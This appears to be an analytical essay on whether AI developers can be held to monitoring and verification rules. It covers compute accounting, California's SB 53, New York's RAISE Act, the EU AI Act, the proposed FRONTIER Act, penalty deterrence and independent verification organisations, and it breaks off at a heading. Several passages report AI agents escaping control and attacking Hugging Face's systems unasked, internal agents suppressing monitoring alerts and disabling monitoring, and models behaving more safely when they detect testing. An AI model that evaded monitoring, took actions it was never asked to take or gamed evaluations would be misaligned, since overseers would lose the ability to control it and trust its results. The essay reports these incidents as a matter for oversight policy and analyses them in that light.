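# Can AI developers be held to monitoring rules without stifling development?

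## What it means to bind a developer to monitoring

In AI governance, monitoring is the continuing observation of a developer's models, staff decisions or computers by someone able to report what they see. The observer may be a hired auditor, a regulator, a safety researcher stationed inside the company or, in some proposals, a device attached to the company's computers. Governments have begun to ask for it. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. The pledges are voluntary, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes California's SB 53 as a law under which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies have the power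 to check their claims.

Monitoring is difficult under both arrangements because the developer owns the computers, employs the staff and keeps the records, so it controls most of what the watcher sees.

Even a developer that cooperates with evaluators can limit what the public is able to check. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic gave it extensive non-public data but kept the right to remove non-public information from the published account. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic's reason, plausibly, was that the details might help other AI developers go faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say where they relied on missing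 material, but the public cannot examine the main evidence for them. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four companies, the redactions hid nothing important to the conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the text.

Redaction limits what the public learns, but the evaluator may also see only what the company chooses to share. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied the drafts, and METR obtained further evidence in writing and in conversation when it followed up on the arguments. This is a reasonable way to work with a company that wants an honest review, but it would offer little protection against one that did not. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has made a similar point about the company's safety documents, which run to hundreds of pages: "we are still the ones choosing what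 to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, 2026).

Verification is therefore stronger than monitoring. It means checking that a developer is keeping a rule, using evidence that does not depend on the developer's word. An observer who sees only what the company has prepared can monitor it for years without verifying anything.

A developer's assurances can be honest and still insufficient. In May 2026, METR reviewed an Anthropic report on the risks of automated research and judged that it did not adequately support its conclusion (METR 2026). The report relied partly on a survey about how people used the model, and METR found the sample too small, the questions too coarse and the framing poor. Anthropic had hidden nothing, but an outsider had less reason than the company to be satisfied with the argument.

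Circumvention is any act by a developer that leaves monitoring formally in place while hiding what it was meant to show. Limits that both sides agree to and disclose, such as METR's redaction terms, do not count, because the reader at least knows that something is missing. Some secrecy is legitimate. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for it: malicious actors could use some of the information, and some of it, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators also need secrecy, because a developer that learns the test questions in advance can prepare a model for them. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that a workable system has to protect both parties. A verifier therefore cannot treat every refusal to disclose as a sign of circumvention,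 and a dishonest developer can take advantage of this.

### Why a careful company might cut corners

Start with a company that calculates coldly. Write G for what it gains by breaking a rule, p for the chance that someone catches it, and L for what it loses if caught. Breaking the rule pays when

G > p × L.

If the loss from getting caught (L) is five times the gain from a breach (G), the verifier's chance of catching the breach (p) must be better than one in five to deter it. Fines and other penalties determine L. Verification determines p, which is close to zero without it, however large the fine. Competition affects G, because the gain from skipping a few months of tests grows with the value of a few months' lead.

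Most companies would say they do not reason like that, and perhaps they don't, but even a well-meaning company has a problem if it cannot check what its rivals are doing. Suppose it would gladly test a model for three extra months if its rivals did the same. If it waits and they do not, it loses customers and staff, and the riskier models reach the market anyway, so its caution does very little for safety. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about both companies and states, and cites reports that leading AI companies fell short of promised safety investment, rushed out products and suppressed whistleblowers. On this view, verification also helps the honest company, because it can be careful without falling behind once it knows that the others are being careful too.

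People inside the industry accept much of the diagnosis. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warns that commercial incentives drive a "race to the bottom". He proposes giving outside evaluators employee-like access as the key step in making any promise to slow down verifiable. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* presents the industry's competing incentives as a reason a slowdown may not happen.

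In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), however, Amodei argues that good practice spreads because job candidates, customers and the press reward it, so one company's safety measures push others to match them. He concedes that this works best for the company in the lead, and that leading also speeds up the field. There is some evidence for this. After Anthropic pledged to take in outside evaluators with employee-level access, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. But in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that the agreements OpenAI signed in November, though welcome and with credible partners, do not meet that promise. If Mowshowitz is right, concern for reputation did more to prompt the promise than to get it fulfilled, which is roughly what one should expect, since candidates and customers can reward only what they can see.

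### The computing behind a model

Much of verification concerns the computers that train and run AI models. A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. During training, computers process a huge amount of text and other data, split into small pieces called tokens, and gradually adjust the parameters to improve the model's predictions. Inference is running the model after training, to answer a customer's question or to do work inside the company.

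Both jobs run on AI chips, processors that carry out many multiplications and additions at once. A leading model needs thousands of them working together, and companies house them in data centres, buildings with the power supply and cooling to run them. The same chips can often train a model one week and serve customers the next, which makes it harder for outsiders to tell what they are being used for.

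The usual measure of a training run is its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. A standard estimate is

C = 6ND,

where C is the total, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from counting. As the model makes a prediction, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much again, another 4. A model with 10^12 parameters (a trillion) and 1.67 × 10^13 training tokens therefore needs

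C = 6 × 10^12 × 1.67 × 10^13 ≈ 10^26 FLOP.

Legal duties begin at compute thresholds of about this size, such as 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. The formula is approximate and leaves out the compute used for failed experiments and inference. For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, N should count only the parameters in use.

A training run of 10^26 operations would be hard to carry out in a small, inconspicuous facility. Nvidia's H100, a chip often used for comparison, can perform at most about 10^15 operations a second. At 40% of that rate, the run would take about 2.9 million chip-days, or 30,000 chips running for a little over three months.

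Monitoring rules count computing operations, even though the worry is what models can do, mainly because operations are easier to verify. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, even developers find many properties of their own models hard to verify directly, and methods for reading a model's inner workings are not yet good enough to prove anything to an outsider. Chips are physical objects that an inspector can locate and measure, and one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones. Data and algorithms are too easy to copy to be tracked this way. But even perfect verification can't make up for a badly chosen rule, and a limit on operations may, as Baker and colleagues acknowledge, miss the harm it was meant to prevent.

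### What a verifier has to establish

Baker and colleagues adapted a framework from nuclear inspection for AI. The developer first declares, in confidence, which large groups of AI chips it owns and what it uses them for. The verifier (a regulator, an independent body or another state) must then establish four things.

1. The developer has described its declared uses truthfully. If it says that a certain body of data and code produced a certain model, they did.
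2. The declared uses comply with the rules. An honest declaration can still describe a breach: a company might openly list training data that includes prohibited biological sequences and hope that nobody notices.
3. The declared computers do nothing else on a large scale. A data centre that reports serving customers might also be training an unreported model.
4. No large undeclared computers exist, whether in a hidden building or scattered over many small sites.

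If all four hold, every large use of AI chips is declared and lawful, so no large-scale breach can have taken place. But this makes the whole system only about as strong as its weakest part. Suppose a verifier would catch a false description 95% of the time, a rule-breaking but honestly declared use 90% of the time, secret work on declared computers 80% of the time and a hidden data centre 20% of the time. A developer bent on cheating will build the hidden data centre if it can afford one, and the chance of catching it will still be 20% even if the verifier spends money on raising the 95% to 99%.

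A developer could commit small breaches in several places at once, each below the size that triggers concern, and combine them. Baker and colleagues suggest allowing a margin for this, for instance by setting the threshold for each check at half the level that matters overall. The framework also covers only large-scale computing, meaning thousands of advanced chips working for months, which spares smaller users from intrusion. But Baker and colleagues admit that a powerful model may not need computing on that scale to be dangerous, and a breach that needs little computing, such as slipping a small amount of forbidden data into a large training run, may go undetected.

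In a fifth case, monitoring can continue on schedule and with everyone's cooperation but stop showing what it should. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and evaluators learn a good deal by reading it. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* warns that competition may push developers towards designs without human-readable reasoning. Evaluators could still monitor those models, but they would have less to read. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, describes systems that can tell a test from real use and may behave more safely during the test, so a clean result is weaker evidence than it used to be.

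Monitoring also depends on when evaluators get access. Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident of 2026, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest here, as it is preparing to become an embedded evaluator itself, but its point about timing holds regardless, because a test at the end of development cannot observe what happened earlier. None of these failures requires an intent to evade monitoring. The verifier loses the same information whether a developer drops readable reasoning to hide something, which is circumvention, or only because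 the new design is faster.

### Missed violations and false alarms

Any check can make two kinds of error. It can miss a violation, or it can raise a false alarm by flagging a developer that kept the rule.

A possible miss came up in the summer of 2026. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but concluded only that it was plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Verifiers will often have evidence like this, which doesn't settle whether the developer complied.

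Measurement error makes misses unavoidable at small scales. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log and disclose how they use their computing, and estimate that extra auditing could hold the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to mislead. That would be a good result, but for a company with the equivalent of a million H100s, 6% is 60,000 chips. By the arithmetic above, that many chips could finish a 10^26 FLOP training run in about seven weeks, so a model of the size that the law singles out could fit within the margin of error.

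A verifier can make the check sensitive to smaller discrepancies, but this produces more false alarms. If 10 of 1,000 large computing jobs break a rule, a check that catches 80% of breaches and wrongly flags 5% of lawful jobs will find 8 of the 10 breaches and also flag about 50 lawful jobs. Only about one alarm in seven is real. The verifier then has to ask for explanations, investigate, and perhaps demand a temporary halt, and most of that burden falls on lawful jobs. If the verifier ignores weak alarms to reduce the burden, it will miss some real breaches.

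### Three tests for a monitoring rule

A rule is worth imposing only if it passes three tests. One is whether anyone can detect a breach, even when the developer knows how the check works and plans around it.

Another question is whether the rule can keep up with the technology. The UN Scientific Advisory Board estimates that training computation has doubled roughly every six months over the past decade. At that rate, the largest training runs would grow sixteenfold in the two years a law might take to pass and come into force. Jake Taylor, who heads Axiomatic AI, sees a widening gap between what AI systems can do and anyone's capacity to check them, which he calls "verification asymmetry" in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026). Baker and colleagues doubt that any fixed limit on computing can hold indefinitely, because chips and algorithms keep improving. They would use verification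 to monitor the most advanced models, so that others have time to prepare defences before the same abilities become cheap.

The last test is how much of a burden verification imposes. It takes money and staff time, and Baker and colleagues warn that unrestrained verification could also expose trade secrets, slow innovation and concentrate power in the hands of the verifiers. Much of this burden falls on developers that have kept every rule, because they have to open their records to prove it.

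## What the laws and bills require, and what a breach costs

Most frontier AI laws in the United States require large developers to write and publish their own plans for managing catastrophic risk, follow them, and tell the truth about them. California, New York and Illinois have enacted such laws. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds an emerging consensus on published frameworks, even though the federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI. The European Union gives its regulator stronger powers to demand information and access. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would add federal minimum standards, compulsory audits and a power to stop a model.

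A developer can undermine any of these arrangements by misleading the people who check on it or keeping evidence from them. The American laws cover misleading statements more fully than obstruction.

### California's SB 53

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained or begun to train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties. Smaller developers must produce a less demanding report, according to a California Assembly analysis.

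A large developer must write, publish and comply with a frontier AI framework. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, reproduced by Public.Law, the framework must describe how the company decides which capabilities would be dangerous, how it tests for them, what safeguards it applies and how it uses outside assessors. It must also cover the security of unreleased model weights (the trained parameters, which a thief could copy and run) and the risks from models the company uses only internally. With each new frontier model, the company must publish a summary of its risk assessments. Every three months, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use. These quarterly summaries are useful because problems can start well before release, as they did in the Hugging Face incident.

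All of this concerns catastrophic risk, a narrow category that excludes a great deal of harm. ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage.

Each developer chooses its own danger thresholds and safeguards, so one with a demanding plan takes on more legal exposure than one with a loose plan. A developer can also change its plan if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends the general approach by arguing that prescriptive rules cannot keep up with the technology. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* presents the law mainly as a way to generate evidence for later rules. Those are good reasons to begin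 with disclosure, but they assume that companies disclose accurate information.

SB 53 forbids a frontier developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk, and forbids a large developer from making one about its compliance with its framework. The ban applies beyond official filings, but it exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

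One commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected that this gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. The objection has some merit. A company cannot leave the compulsory reports blank, but its lawyers may well advise against volunteering anything more, and they would probably first cut material like a candid interview about what worries the safety team. The good-faith exemption reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

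The same section of the code neither bans obstructing an outside assessor nor requires the company to give assessors any particular access. A developer could let its evaluators see very little and still comply, as long as it reported this truthfully. It may also redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must then describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years, but the section does not require it to send that text to the state.

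Incident reporting has a similar gap, in that California addresses a model that deceives its developer more directly than a developer that obstructs its monitors. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to a summary in the National Law Review. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) lists among these incidents a model deceiving its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception counts only if it occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

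Loss of control over a model is also a reportable incident, but only if it causes death or bodily injury. The Assembly analysis shows that legislators narrowed some of the categories to events that result in harm. This spares the regulator trivial reports, but it also means that a company could lose control of its models many times and, if by luck nobody was hurt, not have to report it under this category. The Carnegie Endowment report lists getting the government enough information about serious incidents among the tasks California still has to finish.

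The maximum penalty for a large developer is $1 million per violation, down from $10 million in an earlier version of the bill. Only the attorney general can seek it, since the law gives private parties no right to sue, according to another summary in the National Law Review.

### The first disputes in California

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within weeks. In February 2026 OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, which it classed as a high cybersecurity risk under its own framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework required special safeguards for such models, meant to prevent behaviour such as deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

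OpenAI replied that it needed the safeguards only when a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for long periods), and that it believed this model lacked such autonomy. It admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on proxy tests and its own experts' judgement. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for autonomous work, and that the company should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release.

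Whether or not OpenAI complied, the episode shows how much a self-written rule depends on its author. OpenAI drafted the framework, ran the tests and supplied the interpretation that put it in compliance. The good-faith exemption covers statements but not the duty to follow the framework, so an honest misreading would still be a breach, but someone would have to prove it was a misreading. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

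The larger case concerns Hugging Face. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and subpoenaed OpenAI on 29 September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued on 16 November. The suit asks a judge to order changes in OpenAI's practices and to take away any profits from the allegedly risky conduct, according to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

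The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public of constant oversight but missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it thwarted the investigation by answering subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

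OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson told Boone that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that OpenAI has published detailed technical and independent reports and engaged constructively with the attorney general. The court has not yet decided the case.

The complaint's caption cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, both far older than SB 53, but not SB 53 itself. This may be because the older laws fit the facts better. The Hugging Face attack was serious, but it did not kill anyone or cause a billion dollars of damage, and a general law against unfair and deceptive business does not require harm on that scale. The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* reports that the attorney general's office is also building up its in-house expertise on AI.

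### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act is much like SB 53. According to Governor Kathy Hochul's announcement of the signing in December 2025, large developers must publish their safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The attorney general can sue over missing reports and false statements, for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Act also creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. It does not take effect until 1 January 2027.

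Illinois modeled SB 315, enacted in mid-2026, on the other two laws, and it also relies on safety frameworks, transparency and incident reports, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026). KPMG suggests that the three laws could become a de facto national standard if Congress doesn't act, because developers would be unlikely to write a different safety plan for each state. KPMG also warns that some state AI laws may face a federal challenge under a presidential executive order.

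The EU AI Act covers more companies and gives the regulator more power. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* explains that the Act sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American figure, and that the European Commission can also designate smaller models as risky because of what they can do. Under Article 55, the developer of such a model must test it, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties apply to models placed on the European market. It is less clear how far they apply to models that a company uses only internally, which the Californian law covers more explicitly.

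Articles 91 and 92 let the Commission demand documents and information, and evaluate a model directly or through independent experts, with access that can include source code. Article 93 lets it require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Article 101 lets it fine a developer that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request, or that fails to provide access for an evaluation. Among current laws, Article 101 comes closest to an express ban on obstructing the monitor. It is narrower than a general ban because it applies only if the developer refuses or misleads the Commission after a formal request, and the Commission must know enough to make one.

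The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The duties have applied since August 2025, but developers of models on the market before then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has had the power to fine only since August 2026, so it has had little time to use it.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925) in July 2026, and it remains a bill. It would sort developers into three tiers, with each tier also carrying the duties of those below it. The financial tests cover the previous 36 months and include affiliated companies.

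| Tier | Who belongs to it | What the tier adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 operations | A transparency report with each new model; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | A published framework; a yearly outside audit; regular reports on risks from internal use; federal registration |
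| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Continuing assessment by an independent verification organisation, which the government licenses |

The spending test covers companies that California's revenue test can miss. A young laboratory might spend billions on training before it has much to sell, and it would belong to the large tier once its revenue over three years passed $50 million.

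Large developers would still write their own frameworks, but a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for them. That would address part of the complaint about SB 53, whose minimum requirement Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project described as little more than "a voluntary safety plan of your choice". The yearly audit would address another part, because an outside auditor would decide whether the developer had followed its plan. Neither the auditor nor the developer could have a financial interest in the other, and the audit fee could not depend on the result.

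The bill also covers more incidents than SB 53. It includes any loss of control over a frontier model, whether or not anyone is injured, and any unauthorised access to model weights. A model that deceives its developer to subvert monitoring counts on the same terms as in California. As a possible example, Boone mentions OpenAI's report in October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Whether a developer had to report such a case would depend on whether the agents used deception and whether the episode showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. The developer would be the first to judge this.

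Obstruction gets more attention here than in SB 53. Auditors must have timely access to the records, staff and systems they reasonably need. A very large developer that denies its verification organisation this access faces a fine for each day it does so, and the organisation's report must describe any material limits on what it could see. When a developer redacts a document before publishing it, the Under Secretary gets the unredacted copy. A developer can still forbid an auditor to copy documents, restrict note-taking and require the work to be done on its premises. These restrictions have legitimate uses, but they would also slow down an auditor who was close to finding a problem.

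The bill's truthfulness rules are narrower. It forbids knowingly false or misleading statements in the transparency report for a new model. It also penalises material misrepresentations and omissions in a very large developer's written response to an assessment, and false information in the registration. It has no general ban on misleading a monitor, and no rule as broad as California's on public statements about catastrophic risk. General federal criminal law already covers lying to a federal official, but a private auditor is not one, so a misleading answer in an interview with an auditor may violate neither that law nor the bill.

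Most violations would cost up to $1 million each, with each further day counting as a separate violation. The US attorney general could sue, and so could any state attorney general who has opted in to receive the reports. Failing to register, or registering with false information, would cost $10,000 a day.

The bill would also override much of the state law described above. States could no longer adopt or enforce laws that place new substantive obligations on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reports. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Section-by-Section Summary* names SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as the targets. States would keep their generally applicable laws, so a suit like California's against OpenAI, which is based on unfair competition and nuisance, could probably still go ahead.

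The draft's clause preempting state law has no start date of its own and would presumably apply from enactment, but developers would have a year to publish their federal frameworks and commission their first audits. For up to a year, a large developer might therefore have no enforceable state or federal duty to follow a published safety plan. Congress could fix this with one sentence delaying preemption until the federal duties begin.

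### Who may stop a model

Besides fines after a breach, the bill lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model's development, release or internal use if the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning one that is present or impending.

After a preliminary determination, the Secretary can issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent. It then has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of that request and bears the burden of showing that adequate evidence supports the order. A final order requires a written finding from the Secretary, lasts 90 days, and can be renewed only with a new finding.

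An order would also cover modified copies of the model and, unless the order says otherwise, later models trained in substantial part on the original model's outputs. Disobeying an order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and anyone who did so wilfully could face up to ten years in prison.

Except on constitutional claims, no court could review a provisional order until a final order followed. A judge could then set aside the final order only if it was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. A company might lose a month and a half of business before any judge reviewed the reasons for the order.

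Anthropic has circulated a different draft bill in Congress, and Politico published it on 16 October 2026. The Next Web reported that month, in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, that the draft would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and that evaluators would not need a licence. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws, but the company conceded that the wording of this provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

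The two texts use much the same test of danger, so the dispute is mostly about who applies it first. The main objection to Anthropic's version is that the government may lack evidence when it needs to act. In an emergency the developer holds nearly all the facts, so a government that must prove its case first may have to wait for information that the developer is slow to provide. Speed is a lesser objection, since courts can issue urgent orders within days or even hours when they have enough evidence.

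The reply is that officials can abuse a broad power to stop models. The Secretary of Commerce is a political appointee, and an order against one company's best model would send its customers to a rival. An administration could use the threat of an order to extract favours or to punish a company for criticising it. Obernolte's bill includes some safeguards against this. The Secretary would have to notify Congress within three days, could not issue a second provisional order on the same facts, and would have to lift an order once the danger had passed. The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk.

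These safeguards are worth having, but none of them involves a judge during the first 45 days. A compromise seems possible in which the Secretary could still act at once, but a court would have to confirm the order within about a week on a modest standard of proof. A company singled out for political reasons would then get an independent hearing before the damage became severe.

### Whether the penalties deter

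A fine deters a company that weighs only expected gains and losses only if p × L, the chance of getting caught times the loss, exceeds the gain G. For a company with revenue of $5 billion a year, or about $13.7 million a day, a fine of $1 million a day is about 7% of daily revenue, and $10 million a day is about 73%. These shares are very different for companies of other sizes. The first row below shows the smallest company that could enter the FRONTIER Act's top tier, with revenue of $5 billion over three years, or an average of $1.67 billion a year.

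| Revenue per year | Revenue per day | $1 million a day | $10 million a day | EU maximum (3% of turnover) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.67 billion | $4.6 million | 22% | 219% | $50 million |
| $5 billion | $13.7 million | 7% | 73% | $150 million |
| $50 billion | $137 million | 0.7% | 7% | $1.5 billion |

SB 53's maximum penalty is smaller still, because it is $1 million per violation and does not increase with each day a violation continues. That is less than two hours' revenue for the $5 billion company.

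Whether a fine deters a breach depends on how much the company gains from it, and revenue gives only a sense of scale. Suppose the $5 billion company can release a model 60 days early by skipping a required assessment, and that this raises its revenue by 20% for those 60 days, a gain of about $164 million. A fine of $1 million a day for 60 days comes to $60 million, so the company profits even if it is certain to be caught. At $10 million a day, the total is $600 million, and the fine deters the breach if the chance of detection is above about 27%.

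For a company ten times as large, the same early release is worth $1.64 billion, so the $600 million fine would not deter it even if detection were certain. A fixed fine deters companies less as they grow, and the companies with the most computing power, which are also the most likely to train the most dangerous models, tend to be the largest.

The EU's percentage-based fine avoids that problem, since 3% of annual turnover is about 11 days' revenue for a company of any size. In this example the gain is worth 12 days' revenue, so even the maximum EU fine would fall just short if detection were certain, and much further short at real detection rates, which are well below 100%. Legislators could raise the percentage or, more usefully, improve the chance of detection, since doubling that chance raises the expected fine as much as doubling the fine itself.

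These figures probably overstate the expected fines. They assume that a court imposes the maximum, but every statute here allows it to impose less. If a regulator detects half of all breaches, proves half of those it detects and wins half the maximum when it succeeds, the expected fine is an eighth of the maximum. On the other hand, a single episode can involve several violations, such as a missing report, a denied request for access and a departure from the framework, and a court could fine the company for each. Reputational damage also makes a breach worse for the company, at least when the breach becomes public.

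The $10 million rate applies only when a developer defies an emergency order, which is hard to do secretly and which few companies would try. The rate is $1 million for the conduct that most concerns a verifier, such as hiding an incident or keeping an assessor away from the evidence.

Other sanctions can do what a fixed fine cannot. A court can order a company to give up its profits from a breach, as California is asking in the OpenAI case, and this grows with the gain automatically. It does not deter by itself, because a company that sometimes keeps the profit and at worst gives it back has still made a good bet. Write F for an additional fine. Breaking the rule then pays unless

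F > G × (1 − p) / p.

If the chance of detection is 50%, the additional fine must exceed the gain from the breach, and if the chance is 25%, it must exceed three times the gain.

An executive who might ignore a fine borne by shareholders is likely to take ten years in prison seriously, whatever the company's size. But the FRONTIER Act reserves prison, too, for wilful breaches of emergency orders.

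Suspension is the heaviest commercial sanction, and it gives companies an incentive to conceal danger. If the $5 billion company reports evidence of an imminent danger and the Secretary halts all its sales for 45 days, it loses about $616 million in revenue. If it conceals the evidence for the same 45 days, a single continuing violation costs it at most $45 million, and only if someone finds out. These figures are not all a company would consider, since a real order might restrict one model or one use and cost far less, and a company whose hidden danger turned into a disaster would face ruin. Still, the bill punishes defying an order far more severely than concealing a danger, even though the government cannot issue an order about a danger it doesn't know about.

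Congress could narrow the difference by making it a crime to deliberately conceal an imminent catastrophic risk, or by treating developers more leniently if they report promptly. Either change would still need someone inside or close to the company who could recognize that it had concealed something.

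## Auditors, embedded evaluators and whistleblowers

No one can penalize a company for concealing a danger until someone notices it. That may be an auditor the company hires for a set task, a safety evaluator stationed inside the company, or an employee who sees something wrong. An auditor mostly works from records and interviews after the event, while an embedded evaluator can watch decisions as people make them. An employee may know things that neither outsider would think to ask about.

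### Compliance and adequacy

The FRONTIER Act describes the work of outside checkers in some detail, and it separates two jobs that are easy to confuse.

A compliance audit compares what a company did with what it promised in its framework. Suppose a company promises to test each new model for its ability to help build biological weapons, and to add safeguards to any model that scores above 50%. The auditor asks for the test results and release dates and interviews the people who approved the release, to check whether the company ran the test and acted on the result. The U.S. House of Representatives text of the bill requires the auditor's report to state whether the company substantially complied, explain any material departures, and assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge of the framework have the power to enforce it.

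If the model scored 48%, the company passes this audit even if the test was too easy or the 50% limit far too generous. The bill has the licensed independent verification organisation (IVO) judge whether the plan is adequate. The largest developers would need both checks.

| | Compliance audit | IVO assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs one | Large and very large developers | Very large developers only |
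| What it decides | Whether the company followed its own framework | Whether the framework and the company's practices control catastrophic risk well enough |
| How often | Once a year | At least every six months |
| Who gets the report first | The developer | The developer and the government at the same time |

OpenAI's dispute with the Midas Project shows how a compliance auditor differs from an IVO. The dispute depended on how to read an ambiguous passage in OpenAI's framework. A compliance auditor would have had to pick a reading, but an IVO could have called the framework inadequate under either one.

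### How an assessment would run

The developer must give its IVO timely access, on request, to unredacted records, staff and systems. Any security rules it imposes must be reasonable and narrowly tailored to protect its secrets. The IVO then examines the framework, the company's governance, how it monitors risks and what it did about the ones it found, including risks from models it uses only internally.

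The IVO sends its report to the company and the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security at the same time, so the company cannot hold it back or ask for changes before the government sees it. The company has 14 days to describe what it will do about any recommendations, and the IVO then has seven days to judge whether that response is adequate. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must send the Under Secretary a summary of the findings with the IVO's opinion.

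Two faster procedures apply between reports. If new information overturns an earlier favourable finding, the IVO must file a supplemental report within seven days. If the IVO determines that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours so that the Secretary can consider an emergency order. The 72 hours run from the IVO's determination, so an IVO could spend three weeks confirming a worrying sign without missing the deadline.

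Access "upon request" is also limited, because the IVO has to know what to request. It is unclear what would follow an unfavourable report. The bill requires a developer to respond to recommendations and penalises it for misrepresenting its response, but does not itself require the developer to follow the recommendations. It leaves the Under Secretary to write rules on when corrective action becomes compulsory. If those rules are weak, a developer could truthfully reply that it disagrees, publish the criticism and carry on, unless the danger were imminent.

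The definition of adequacy is also more lenient than it looks. Risk mitigation is acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Suppose a model is expected to bring $50 billion in benefits but has a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. It passes because the expected loss is $10 billion. A further safeguard costing $100 million might halve the chance of disaster, reducing the expected loss by $5 billion, but the model passes without it. An IVO could suggest the safeguard but would struggle to call it necessary. A better test would be whether further safeguards are worth their cost, which requires no more information than the bill's test.

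Nobody can estimate such figures precisely, so the IVO has a lot of discretion, and much depends on whether it is free to use that discretion.

### What keeps an IVO honest

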